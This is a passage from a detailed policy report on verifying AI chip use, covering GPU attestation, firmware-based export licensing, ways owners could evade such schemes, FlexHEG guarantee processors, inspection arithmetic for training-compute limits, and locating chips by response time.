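Lawful owners must also be able to comply with a duty to report. Since Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does not attest Hopper GPUs, a reporting rule would have to require CC mode on H100s or exempt them. Owners whose CPUs don't support CC mode would need an exemption or new hardware. Each exemption adds chips that lawfully don't report. A missing report then becomes weaker evidence of smuggling, and smugglers have a better excuse for not reporting.

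Requiring companies to report does not change what a report contains. A company could answer every request on time with an accurate report and still train a forbidden model between requests.

The duty is weakest against owners whom the regulator can't identify. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Epoch AI matched only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total, to specific facilities, though it looked only for large data centers and relied on public sources. Satellite images reliably reveal facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

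Baker and colleagues argue that a system of checks is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will choose the route with the lowest risk of being caught. If the checks on known chips would catch a violation 95% of the time, and the search for hidden chips only 20% of the time, a careful violator would use hidden chips and face about a 20% chance of being caught. Better attestation of the known chips would not raise that chance.

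Factories could build new reporting mechanisms into future chips before they reach customers, but existing chips would have to be found first. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), finding them would depend on owners' declarations, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would probably be less reliable than factory installation. Attestation can still narrow the search, because a regulator with access to Nvidia's certificate records could cross off every chip that attests and look for the rest.

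## Proposals to license exported chips through signed firmware

Export officials have little leverage over a chip's owner once the chip has left the country. Offline licensing would give them more. The chip would work for a set amount of use, then stop or slow down until the owner installed a new licence signed by a government or another authority. The chip would not need an internet connection, because the licence is a small file that the owner can carry to it by hand. Unlike an expired licence, a failed attestation does not switch an Nvidia GPU off.

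### The proposals

In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an early version of this idea in *Secure, Governable Chips*. The report proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and, where rules required an operating licence, the licence was valid. CNAS counts Nvidia among the companies whose chips already have many of the necessary features, but warns that commercial versions of these features typically can't withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. It estimates that closing this gap would take leading companies 18 months to four years. In the meantime, a firmware update could add a basic licence check to chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling.

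Ten days later, the research organization RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues. According to its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper describes two mechanisms for limiting the use of American-designed chips, along with likely attacks on them and defenses. According to Rohlf (2024), a critique of both papers, the CNAS and RAND designs are similar. GPUs already report their operations, temperature and power use, and a licensing system could use this data to measure and limit what a chip does.

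Both papers responded to a request from the US Commerce Department. In October 2023, the department asked for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models and indicated that chips with such hardware might be exempt from the export restrictions (CNAS, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, 2024).

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) then described the simplest version Petrie could work out, which needs only new firmware. He guessed that a chip company could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and deploy it within a year, including on chips it had already sold. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed a much more secure design that requires new circuits.

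| | Security module (CNAS) | Firmware only (Petrie, 2024) | Embedded blocks (Petrie, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing features reused | Firmware verification and attestation | Secure boot, rollback protection, protected storage | Few, since the blocks are new hardware |
| What the company must add | A hardened module that can block the chip | Firmware that checks licences and counts use | Thousands of small circuits in each chip |
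| Expected attacker | Three levels, up to one who attacks openly | An owner who can't alter thousands of chips physically | A secret billion-dollar project, ideally also a state |
| Time needed | 18 months to 4 years | Up to 1 year | Several years |

RAND's paper has no column, but Petrie credits it with several points about attackers, including that the most important attacks to prevent are those an owner could cheaply repeat on thousands of chips.

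### How a licence would work

In Petrie's firmware design, licensing an H100 would go roughly as follows:

1. The owner reads the chip's identity number and sends it to the authority, by email if necessary. The authority can also ask who owns the chip, where it is and what it is for.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles.
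3. The owner loads the file onto the chip. At the next start-up, after secure boot, the firmware checks the authority's signature and confirms that the licence is for this chip. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The firmware records the licence as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

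Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, which is roughly the speed of an H100, that lasts

10^15 / (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 590,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

Clock cycles measure how long a chip has run but reveal almost nothing about what it has computed. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and because he wanted only to turn chips on or off. The authority therefore couldn't use them to distinguish a forbidden training run from a chatbot, and would have to trust the owner's description of the work in the licence application.

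Petrie would have a regulator sign the licences, because a chip company might approve doubtful customers to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them. Nvidia could still deliver the signed files, much as it already delivers licences for its virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share a GPU. Customers can download those licences and upload them by hand to a licence server with no connection to Nvidia. But the virtual GPU licences unlock only the software, and the GPU itself works without them.

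### Four ways to cheat

To keep using a chip without permission, its owner could attack the firmware, the record of used licenses or the chip's identity. Each attack needs its own defense, and Nvidia documents some of these defenses better than others.

| Defense | What an owner could do without it | Does Nvidia document it for the H100? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Delete the licence check | Yes |
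| Rollback protection | Reinstall older signed firmware that has no licence check | Yes for the board's flash memory, unclear for firmware that the driver loads |
| Protected storage that survives power loss | Use the same licence again after every restart | Only by implication, with unknown capacity |
| Fixed identity for each chip | Use one licence on thousands of chips | Yes |

Secure boot alone cannot enforce licensing because Nvidia's signature on old firmware stays valid. The usual remedy is to store the lowest firmware version the chip will accept in a counter that can only go up, and to raise it with each important update. If version 10 introduces the licence check and sets the minimum to 10, the chip will refuse version 9 even though Nvidia signed it.

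Petrie's evidence that the H100 has this protection is Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, one version of the chip. According to the brief, secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation are provided by the "CEC device", the extra security chip that guards the board's flash memory. It authenticates the GPU's firmware memory before the GPU starts. However, much of the H100's firmware comes with the driver instead. If Nvidia put the licence check in the firmware that comes with the driver, the protection in the brief might not cover it, and an owner could perhaps remove the check by installing an older driver. Nvidia could avoid this by putting the check in the flash memory or by having the FSP refuse old versions of the GSP's firmware.

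Petrie reasons that the H100 must also have some protected storage, since rollback protection has to keep the minimum firmware version somewhere. That seems right, but the storage may be inside the separate security chip, which an owner could replace. He also doesn't know how much of it is free. The most secure option would be eFuses, tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, but he guesses that only tens or hundreds of them might be unused.

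If an H100 had 100 spare fuses and blew one for each 90-day licence, the fuses would last almost 25 years without interruptions. But in Petrie's design, the chip loses the unused part of a licence whenever it powers off, and needs a new licence to start again. A server that restarted every week would use up all 100 fuses in less than two years.

Petrie also describes an alternative that needs no record of past licences. At each start-up, the chip generates a random number, and the authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number. An old licence fails, as a replayed attestation report does, because its number doesn't match the new one. However, no chip could restart without a reply from the authority. Petrie suggests that the authority reply automatically for chips with prior approval, but staff at a data center with no internet connection would still have to carry files back and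 forth after every power cut.

### How long a smuggled chip would keep working

Suppose an authority issues 90-day licences, each allowing about 1.3 × 10^16 clock cycles, to a data center in Kuala Lumpur. The data center sells some of its H100s to a buyer in a country where the authority would not license them. Unplugging a chip to ship it erases the licence in use, so the buyer can run the chip only with a licence that it has not yet started.

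| The chip's situation | How long it runs for the new owner |
|---|---|
| No unused licence | It doesn't start |
| One unused licence | Up to 90 days, if it never loses power |
| Four unused licences | Up to 360 days |
| One unused licence, with renewals until the authority discovers the sale on day 200 | Up to 270 days |
| Firmware without a licence check | Until it breaks or nobody wants it |

The case in the fourth row is possible because a licence is tied to a chip, not a place. The seller can keep applying for renewals as if the chip were still in Kuala Lumpur, then email each new licence to the buyer. The authority issues renewals on day 90 and day 180, and the second lasts until day 270.

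Shorter licences would help less than one might expect. If each lasted a week, the same chip would stop on day 203 instead of day 270. Most of its useful life comes from the 200 days before anyone notices. For a seller who keeps applying and has no stockpile, the upper limit is

longest useful life = time until discovery + length of one licence

Licensing therefore depends on inspections, location checks or some other way of finding out that a chip has moved. Petrie suggests unannounced inspections, after which the authority would stop renewing licences for any missing chips. To prevent stockpiling, he would also require owners to prove by attestation that they had used their old licences before they received more. On an H100, this attestation would need CC mode.

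The last row of the table is the most serious problem for Hopper and Blackwell. Refusing to issue a licence has no effect on a chip whose firmware does not check for one. The new owner only has to avoid installing the update. Secure boot will continue to accept the old firmware because Nvidia signed it and the chip's minimum firmware version is still low enough to allow it.

Petrie suggests several ways to get existing owners to update. A government could require the update by law or make it a condition of easier approval for future purchases, and Nvidia could make it a condition of the warranty. These measures might work on a cloud company that wants more GPUs, but smugglers have no warranty and don't apply for export licences. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.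 An update released now would not affect the chips already there unless their owners chose to install it.

Time reduces the problem only in relative terms. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that growth continued and every new chip had a licence check, then after two years the older chips would provide

1 / 2^(24/10) ≈ 19%

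of the total, assuming none of them had broken. But there would be just as many of them as before, and smugglers would have a good reason to look for them. Nvidia could also have built a great many more unlicensed chips by the time it was ready to start. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, consider methods that work on existing chips especially valuable for this reason.

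### One flaw for every chip

Rohlf's main objection to firmware licensing is that every H100 would run the same licence check, so a bug that let an owner skip it on one chip would let owners skip it on all of them. He expects a state to extract the firmware and search it for such bugs, and perhaps to try to steal the source code.

The economics favor the attacker, who can spread the cost of one exploit over many chips. If finding and exploiting a general flaw costs $10 million, an owner of 10,000 H100s would spend $1,000 per chip, a small addition to the $30,000 price that Baker and colleagues use. If each chip instead required $10,000 of laboratory work, the total would be $100 million and would grow with every chip added. Rohlf argues that a licensing system has long-term value only if attacks on it are extremely expensive and get little cheaper with repetition.

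Nvidia could fix a bug, but the fix would reach only the chips whose owners installed it. Petrie acknowledges that the owner of a chip last updated before the fix could exploit the flaw indefinitely. A licensing authority might put some pressure on owners by refusing to renew their licences until they updated, and CNAS lists forced updates among the benefits of offline licensing. This would not work on an owner with a working exploit, who would no longer need a licence.

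An owner might also physically tamper with the signals that the meter counts or the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie takes up RAND's suggestion of comparing several meters and cancelling the licence if their readings differ, but he does not expect firmware to stop a skilled attacker with good equipment. He hopes such an attack would be too slow and unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips.

Kulp and Petrie, who worked on two of the 2024 proposals, also contributed to O'Gara and colleagues' report, which came out of a workshop with hardware security researchers. The report is more cautious than the proposals about using existing parts. It notes that engineers designed the counters and protected memory in today's chips to resist other attackers, and that they would become much bigger targets if a licensing system relied on them, so it recommends testing them rigorously before using them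 this way.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips require periodic authorization and disable themselves without it. The paper presents this only as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, with export controls still in place. That goal is more defensible than making all smuggled chips useless, because a check that stopped only the less skilled smugglers would still have some value.

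Petrie's 2025 design aims to make licensing harder to bypass by replacing the single firmware check with thousands of separate security blocks in each chip. Each block would control a small but essential function, such as adding numbers or directing data, and would stop that function unless it had its own valid licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

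The blocks would take up very little room. Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors for each, so 10,000 blocks on a chip the size of an H100 would use

(10,000 × 40,000) / 80 billion = 0.5%

of its transistors. In the main design, the blocks also contain no secrets for an attacker to steal. Each one generates a random number and checks the reply with a public key built into the circuit. But nobody can add circuits to a finished chip, so this design is no use for Hopper or Blackwell. For those two generations, firmware is the only one of Petrie's options available, with all its weaknesses.

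### Backdoors and kill switches

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a cut-down Hopper chip made for China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's complaint of "serious security issues". According to the regulator, American AI experts had said that Nvidia's chips can track their location and be shut down remotely. American researchers had published proposals for such features, but those proposals do not show that Nvidia has built them, and the quoted statement gives no technical details.

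Nvidia published its response in English and Chinese, addressing both governments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company denied that its GPUs have hidden controls and urged American policymakers to drop proposals that would require them. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the author as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer.

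Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in control is a single point of failure that hackers would eventually find. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Nvidia writes that the mere existence of the government's access undermined confidence in the systems. The post accepts features like remote wiping on a phone because the user controls them and can opt out. It compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

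Supporters of licensing answer that it is not a remote control. Under offline licensing, the chip stops when a known allowance runs out, not because someone sends it a command, and CNAS describes the result as "consistent and predictable to the end user". CNAS also cites the Clipper chip as an example of bad design and argues that licensing requires neither secret monitoring nor a backdoor. Petrie supports the same choice on practical grounds, since an "off" signal would never reach a smuggled chip with no internet connection.

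This reply addresses secrecy and surprise, since an owner who knows the terms can plan around them and a hacker who gets into the data center's network would have no shutdown command to send. In Nvidia's car comparison, the dealer would no longer have a remote control, but the car would need a new code every 90 days.

The buyer would still depend on whoever issues the codes. If the US government refused to renew the licences of every chip in a country, those chips would all stop within 90 days of running time, apart from any with licences in reserve. Petrie himself calls his 2024 scheme a "firmware-based off-switch". Shorter licences would make it harder to distinguish from a switch triggered by a remote signal. With the daily licences assumed in one estimate in his 2025 paper, chips could stop within a day of a political decision, and the difference might not matter to their owner.

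Nvidia's objection about a single point of failure is also partly valid. Petrie's list of threats includes an attacker who destroys every copy of the authority's signing keys, which would permanently disable all the chips. It also includes one who steals the keys and can then license anything. He suggests keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to approve each signature and using different keys for different batches of chips. These precautions are sensible, but a hospital running its diagnostic model on an H100 would depend on them, which it doesn't today.

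Secure boot restricts a GPU to firmware that Nvidia has signed, so Nvidia could add a licence check in a later update even if the GPU had no kill switch when it was sold. Owners could decline that update, but they couldn't replace it with their own firmware. A Chinese regulator can test the hardware in a laboratory, but has to trust Nvidia's promise about what it will sign in future.

The dispute may matter more now that the United States allows some of these exports. In January 2026, it moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). A lawful Chinese buyer could in principle accept a licence check as a condition of sale. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by CNAS and rebuilding.tech, proposes a similar exchange, with easier exports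 for chips that have stronger security features. The buyer would then know about the check and consent to it, as Nvidia asks in its post. But Beijing summoned Nvidia over a shutdown feature that the company says doesn't exist, and Beijing might well forbid Chinese companies to buy chips that openly had one.

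## Proposals to verify an international agreement on AI

Export licensing lets one government set terms for chips in another country. In an international agreement on AI, each side would also have to open its own data centers to the other. Such an agreement might limit the number of operations used to train a single model. O'Gara and colleagues cite a precedent for one possible limit, a US executive order that required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

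### What an inspector would have to establish

The inspector needs to know how many chips a party has, how they are connected, and how many operations went into each model. The number of chips limits how much the party can compute. The connections show which chips could have worked on the same model, but the inspector needs a record of the work to tell whether they did.

In Baker and colleagues' proposal, a party first declares its large data centers and what it used them for. The inspector then has to confirm that the declared work took place and followed the rules, that the known data centers did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centers are hidden. Attestation reports would help with a small part of this, mainly by confirming that the declared chips exist.

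Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and only four include verification by the chips themselves. Most of the proposals would therefore require on-site inspections regardless of what information the chips could provide.

### FlexHEG: a second processor beside the GPU

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) is a design that adds a separate checking processor to every AI chip. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2024) proposed it. Petrie also designed the licensing schemes described above, and Ammann and Dalrymple were at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

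In their design, a sealed enclosure contains the GPU and the second processor, later named the guarantee processor. All data and instructions for the GPU pass through the guarantee processor, which checks them against a set of agreed rules. It could block a training run that exceeds a limit, or sign a statement that a run stayed within the limit, without revealing the model. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and permanently disables the GPU, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses.

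A memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set the goal of working prototypes by the end of 2025 and called it essential that nobody could bypass the check without destroying the chip. The program later became less strict. An appendix to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how the definition widened and discusses feasibility problems with the original vision. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) accepts an enclosure that merely shows signs of tampering, as long as the purpose is to verify past use. Such an enclosure works only against a state that wants to keep its violation secret. A state that is ready to break the agreement openly can cut the enclosure open and keep using the chip, so a guarantee about future use still needs an enclosure that destroys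 the chip when someone tampers with it.

Some of this verification could run on existing Nvidia chips. Petrie and Aarne describe work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab that uses hardware keys in the CPU and GPU to sign a record of the software and data in a training run. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. But a developer could do a forbidden training run with other software and not report it.

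New firmware would be harder to avoid. Each Nvidia GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 small control cores, and the GPU System Processor can access everything in the GPU, including its memory. But Nvidia would have to write and sign the firmware, and an owner who defeated secure boot could remove it.

Petrie and Aarne favor the network card for a dedicated guarantee processor. The card connects a GPU to the rest of the cluster, and another company could replace it without redesigning the GPU. It has access to the traffic between servers and can normally read the GPU's memory. On Hopper, however, reading the memory would conflict with attestation, because an H100 can attest only in CC mode, which blocks other devices from reading its memory. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that Nvidia might have to change this.

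The enclosure is also hard to design, because it has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a B200 without leaving a gap for a probe. The best existing enclosures protect small cryptographic devices, and Petrie and Aarne think a nation-state could probably break even those.

They estimate that a research effort costing $10 million to $100 million could lead to deployment in two to four years if the parts fit existing servers easily. If Nvidia and its competitors had to build the processor into their chips, it would be 3.7 to 7.9 years before chips without it stopped mattering for frontier AI.

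### Metering chips and limiting clusters

O'Gara and colleagues describe mechanisms that are closer to Nvidia's existing features. In compute accounting, a meter on the chip records clock cycles or some other measure of activity, and the chip signs the reading with its own key. Nvidia's device identity key and attestation already provide the signing, but the meter is missing, since an H100's attestation report contains no count of the chip's work.

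To control how many chips work together, a manufacturer could assemble them into a "fixed set", in which chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. Alternatively, each chip could check the cryptographic identity of the chips it communicates with and limit them to an authorized number, which a regulator could raise or lower.

Encryption could enforce either limit. If every chip encrypts what it sends, whoever distributes the decryption keys decides which chips can work together. The H100 has dedicated circuits for encrypting its link to the CPU, and Blackwell adds encrypted NVLink. But these keys currently belong to the tenant's session, and no regulator has a say in who gets them.

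Petrie and Aarne describe how an outside authority, such as a regulator, could get a map of every cluster before any work starts. The owner declares a map of the cluster, and each guarantee processor asks the authority for permission to send data to the chips on its part of the map. If the authority approves, it sends back those chips' public keys. The guarantee processor then encrypts its session key so that only the approved chips can read it.

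An owner might get around these limits by sending data through the CPU, though this would be slower. A more worrying method needs only a few compromised chips. Several supposedly separate clusters each train a copy of the same model on different data, and the compromised chips pass averaged updates between them. This produces one model, even though nearly all the chips stay within the limits. Better methods for training over slow connections would make this easier. Another problem with fixed sets is that chips in large clusters fail regularly and have to be replaced.

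### Evidence from outside the chip

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence that shouldn't all fail for the same reason: the chips' own security features, taps on network cables, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to expose a large violation without the others.

The on-chip layer would use the workload certificates described earlier, one for each job. To stop an owner from secretly deleting a certificate, the chip could keep a running count in secure storage. Alternatively, each certificate could state how many GPU-hours the job took, and the inspector would check that the hours add up.

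Taps and sensors can be added to chips that are already in use, and the people who design these devices can put security ahead of speed. But taps can't read encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the keys, so they too conflict with CC mode. The layers that rely on staff need little new technology. They work because it is hard to keep hundreds of people quiet, and OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, for example, lists 287 contributors. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

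| Proposal | Nvidia feature it could reuse | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG in software | Attestation, identity keys, CC mode | Logging software that the developer agrees to run |
| FlexHEG in firmware | Secure boot, the GPU's control processors | Firmware that Nvidia writes and signs |
| FlexHEG with a guarantee processor | Possibly identity keys and encrypted links | The processor and a secure enclosure |
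| Compute accounting (O’Gara and colleagues) | Identity key, attestation | A trustworthy meter |
| Cluster limits (O’Gara and colleagues) | Identity key, encrypted links | Outside control of the encryption keys, tamper detection |
| Workload certificates (Baker and colleagues) | Secure boot, a signing key, optionally CC mode | Firmware that records every job, and proof that it was always running |
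| Taps and sensors (Baker and colleagues) | None | The devices, and a small computing cluster that both sides trust |

### 30,000 valid reports and a limit of 10^26

Suppose an agreement limits each training run to 10^26 operations, and a party declares a data center with 30,000 H100s. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. Together the chips would perform

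30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second

and would reach the limit after

10^26 / (1.2 × 10^19) ≈ 8.3 million seconds ≈ 96 days

On day 100, the inspector asks every chip for an attestation report. She receives 30,000 valid ones, each with a different device identity and her own one-time number. She now knows that the party has access to at least 30,000 genuine H100s running approved firmware. All of the following histories would produce the same reports:

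| What the chips did for 100 days | Largest training run | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| One run on all 30,000 chips | 1.04 × 10^26 | No |
| Three separate runs on 10,000 chips each | 3.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Three runs that secretly exchanged updates | 1.04 × 10^26 | No |
| One run for 50 days, then customers' queries | 5.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Nothing | 0 | Yes |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says Hopper's CC mode is the most relevant existing feature for checking workloads, but suits tasks on one GPU better than whole training runs. The paper's reason is that CC mode doesn't support multiple GPUs, but the mode now covers all eight GPUs in a server. Still, a training run on 30,000 H100s would use 3,750 such servers, and the attestation reports don't show which servers worked together.

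Knowing when the chips started running would help the inspector, because even at full speed they would need 39 days to reach 10^26 operations. If they had been running for only two weeks, the inspector could rule out a breach in that data center without knowing anything about what they computed. But the agreement would have to define what counts as an operation. Petrie and Aarne put the H100 at 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and if those count the same as higher-precision operations, the chips would need only about 19 days.

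For a longer period, she would need to account for the chips' time. In 100 days, 30,000 chips provide 72 million GPU-hours. Suppose the owner produces trustworthy certificates for 60 million of them, all for permitted jobs. The remaining 12 million would allow at most

12 million × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 4.3 × 10^25 operations

This is below the limit even if the chips ran at full speed, so the inspector can tolerate a large gap in the records, as long as none of the certified jobs was secretly part of the same run. A party with a million H100s would have much less room for error. At full speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes 28 million GPU-hours, about 1% of what a million chips provide in 100 days.

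A power record alone can fail to rule out large amounts of hidden computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much, using measurements on A100s, the generation before Hopper. In the worst case, the record could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so it set no useful limit. An owner who matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41% of capacity. When the inspector could also re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions, the figure fell as low as 5.9%.

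If these fractions held for H100s at 10^15 operations per second, the data center could perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, and its owner could hide about 1.1 × 10^26 of them from an inspector who had only the power record. That would be enough to break the limit. Under the strictest conditions, the owner could hide at most 1.5 × 10^25.

The most direct evidence would come from FlexHEG's guarantee processors. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each guarantee processor keeps a list of chips and the number of operations each has performed. Before a chip sends data, its guarantee processor sends this list. The receiver adds any chips missing from its own list and, for each chip on both lists, keeps the higher number. The sum of the numbers on the resulting list is the number of operations that could have contributed to the data.

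A single running total would count some operations twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries for each chip would give the correct total of 3,000. The list for 30,000 chips would take up only about a megabyte, and it would expose the three runs that secretly exchanged updates, unless the bridging chips' guarantee processors were compromised too.

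A developer could still stop a run just below the limit, export the partly trained model and load it again as new outside data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require either an auditor's approval of outside data or a waiting period, perhaps three months, before the developer could use it. They estimate that reaching 10^27 operations through repeated restarts would then take at least 30 months.

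None of this evidence covers chips that the party never declared. About 7,900 hidden H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a year at 40% utilization. They would draw roughly 8 megawatts, below the 10-megawatt threshold for reliably detecting a data center by satellite.

### Whether a rival state can trust Nvidia's root key

The discussion so far has assumed that the inspector trusts Nvidia. An American inspector in China might reasonably do so, but a Chinese inspector in Texas would be relying on an American company to expose an American violation.

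Nvidia holds the root key, writes the reference manifests and keeps much of the firmware closed. It could sign firmware that hides part of a training run and add its hash to the manifest, and every check would pass. It could also certify device keys that exist only in software, which their owner could use to sign anything. There is no evidence that Nvidia has done either, but attestation could not reveal it, because the verifier accepts whatever Nvidia has signed. American inspectors would have the same difficulty with Chinese chips. Huawei is among the companies that have built or announced their own confidential computing, according to Baker and colleagues.

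One remedy is an open design that both sides can study. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest starting from open-source security projects such as OpenTitan. Publication may not be enough, because a deliberate weakness can look like an ordinary design choice. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. Rival states could instead design a part together and justify every choice to each other, which would take longer. Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure may need such a joint design, while existing designs could probably be adapted for the guarantee processor and its software. A whole GPU contains too many trade secrets for either approach to be realistic, which is a reason to use a small, separate guarantee processor.

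An open design also doesn't prove that the installed chip matches it. To check firmware, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides together emulate a correct start-up on a machine both trust and use the resulting measurements as the reference, instead of accepting the manufacturer's list. To check hardware, inspectors could take random chips, strip them layer by layer and compare each layer with the design under an electron microscope, though this destroys the chips.

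Random sampling works well against large-scale cheating and badly against a few special chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing perhaps one device in a thousand. If 1,000 devices are compromised, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

If only 30 chips are compromised, which might be enough to form bridges between clusters, the chance of finding at least one is 3%. Raising it to 95% would require testing about 9.5% of all the chips. For 30,000 H100s at $30,000 each, the inspectors would destroy around $85 million worth of hardware.

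The states could also take away Nvidia's sole power to approve firmware. Under FlexHEG, a chip would accept an update only if enough of the authorized parties had signed it, for example three out of five. That threshold would let three states impose new restrictions on the other two, but requiring all five signatures would let any one state block an urgent security fix. In 2024, Petrie, Aarne and their coauthors proposed a permanent set of minimal rules that owners could always return to, but Petrie and Aarne later conceded that nobody could fix a flaw in those rules without the owners' cooperation.

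It is unclear whether Hopper or Blackwell could support several signers. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the manufacturer's signing key and giving signing authority to someone else. Nvidia doesn't document a way to do that on its GPUs. If Nvidia instead added a firmware check for other parties' signatures, it could presumably remove the check in a later version that it signed alone.

States that cannot agree on one design could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would work only if their outputs matched. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the cost of the added security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. But either side could stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a different output. Both would also still have to trust the enclosure around the two processors, so Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one side's enclosure inside the other's.

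*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device meant to avoid relying on chips that both sides must trust. The paper cites a recent survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique can give enough assurance about a chip's design and manufacture against a highly capable adversary. The device sits on the cables between a data center and the outside world and computes a hash of all the data that passes through. The inspector receives only the hashes, and an optical splitter, a passive piece of glass, lets the owner see exactly what the inspector receives.

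The owner stores the original data. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the owner has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks the result. If the owner has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

This method uses none of Nvidia's security features, so a rival state would not need to trust the root key. It is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving the building, and does not directly prevent the run. Repeating AI computations exactly is also difficult, because the same program can give slightly different results each time. Inspectors would still have to watch the building, since a single cable that bypassed the device could carry a trained model out.

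## Location checks in use: Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Most ideas for governing AI chips have not been implemented, but Nvidia already runs a service, Fleet Intelligence, that shows customers where their GPUs are. In November 2026, the company announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs to use the service. Congress is considering a bill, the Chip Security Act, that could make some kind of location check a legal condition of export. An attestation report doesn't include a chip's location, so a location check needs other evidence, and the most promising source is the time the chip takes to answer a message.

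### Locating a chip by its response time

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. A verifier can send a chip a message, time the reply and work out the greatest possible distance to the chip:

greatest distance = 200 km × (t − p) / 2 = 100 km × (t − p)

Here t is the total time in milliseconds and p is the time the chip spends preparing its reply. Dividing by 2 accounts for the round trip. If p is close to zero, a reply after 4 milliseconds means the chip is within 400 km.

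Kuala Lumpur is about 320 km from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 3.2 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km away, so a chip there needs at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 4 milliseconds, the chip is not in Shenzhen.

An owner can slow a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or the owner may be stalling. If a chip has been smuggled to Shenzhen, a regulator can conclude from its slow reply only that it hasn't been confirmed to be near Singapore.

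Each millisecond of uncertainty about p adds 100 km to the result. The verifier has to subtract the shortest time the chip could take to prepare its reply, because a smuggled chip might be that fast. In the table, a GPU in Kuala Lumpur answers a server in Singapore. The figures assume that the GPU needs at least 50 milliseconds to sign a reply and that the signal spends 4.8 milliseconds in a cable 1.5 times as long as the straight-line distance. The signing times are illustrative.

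| Actual signing time | Total time | Distance the verifier can prove | Rules out Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
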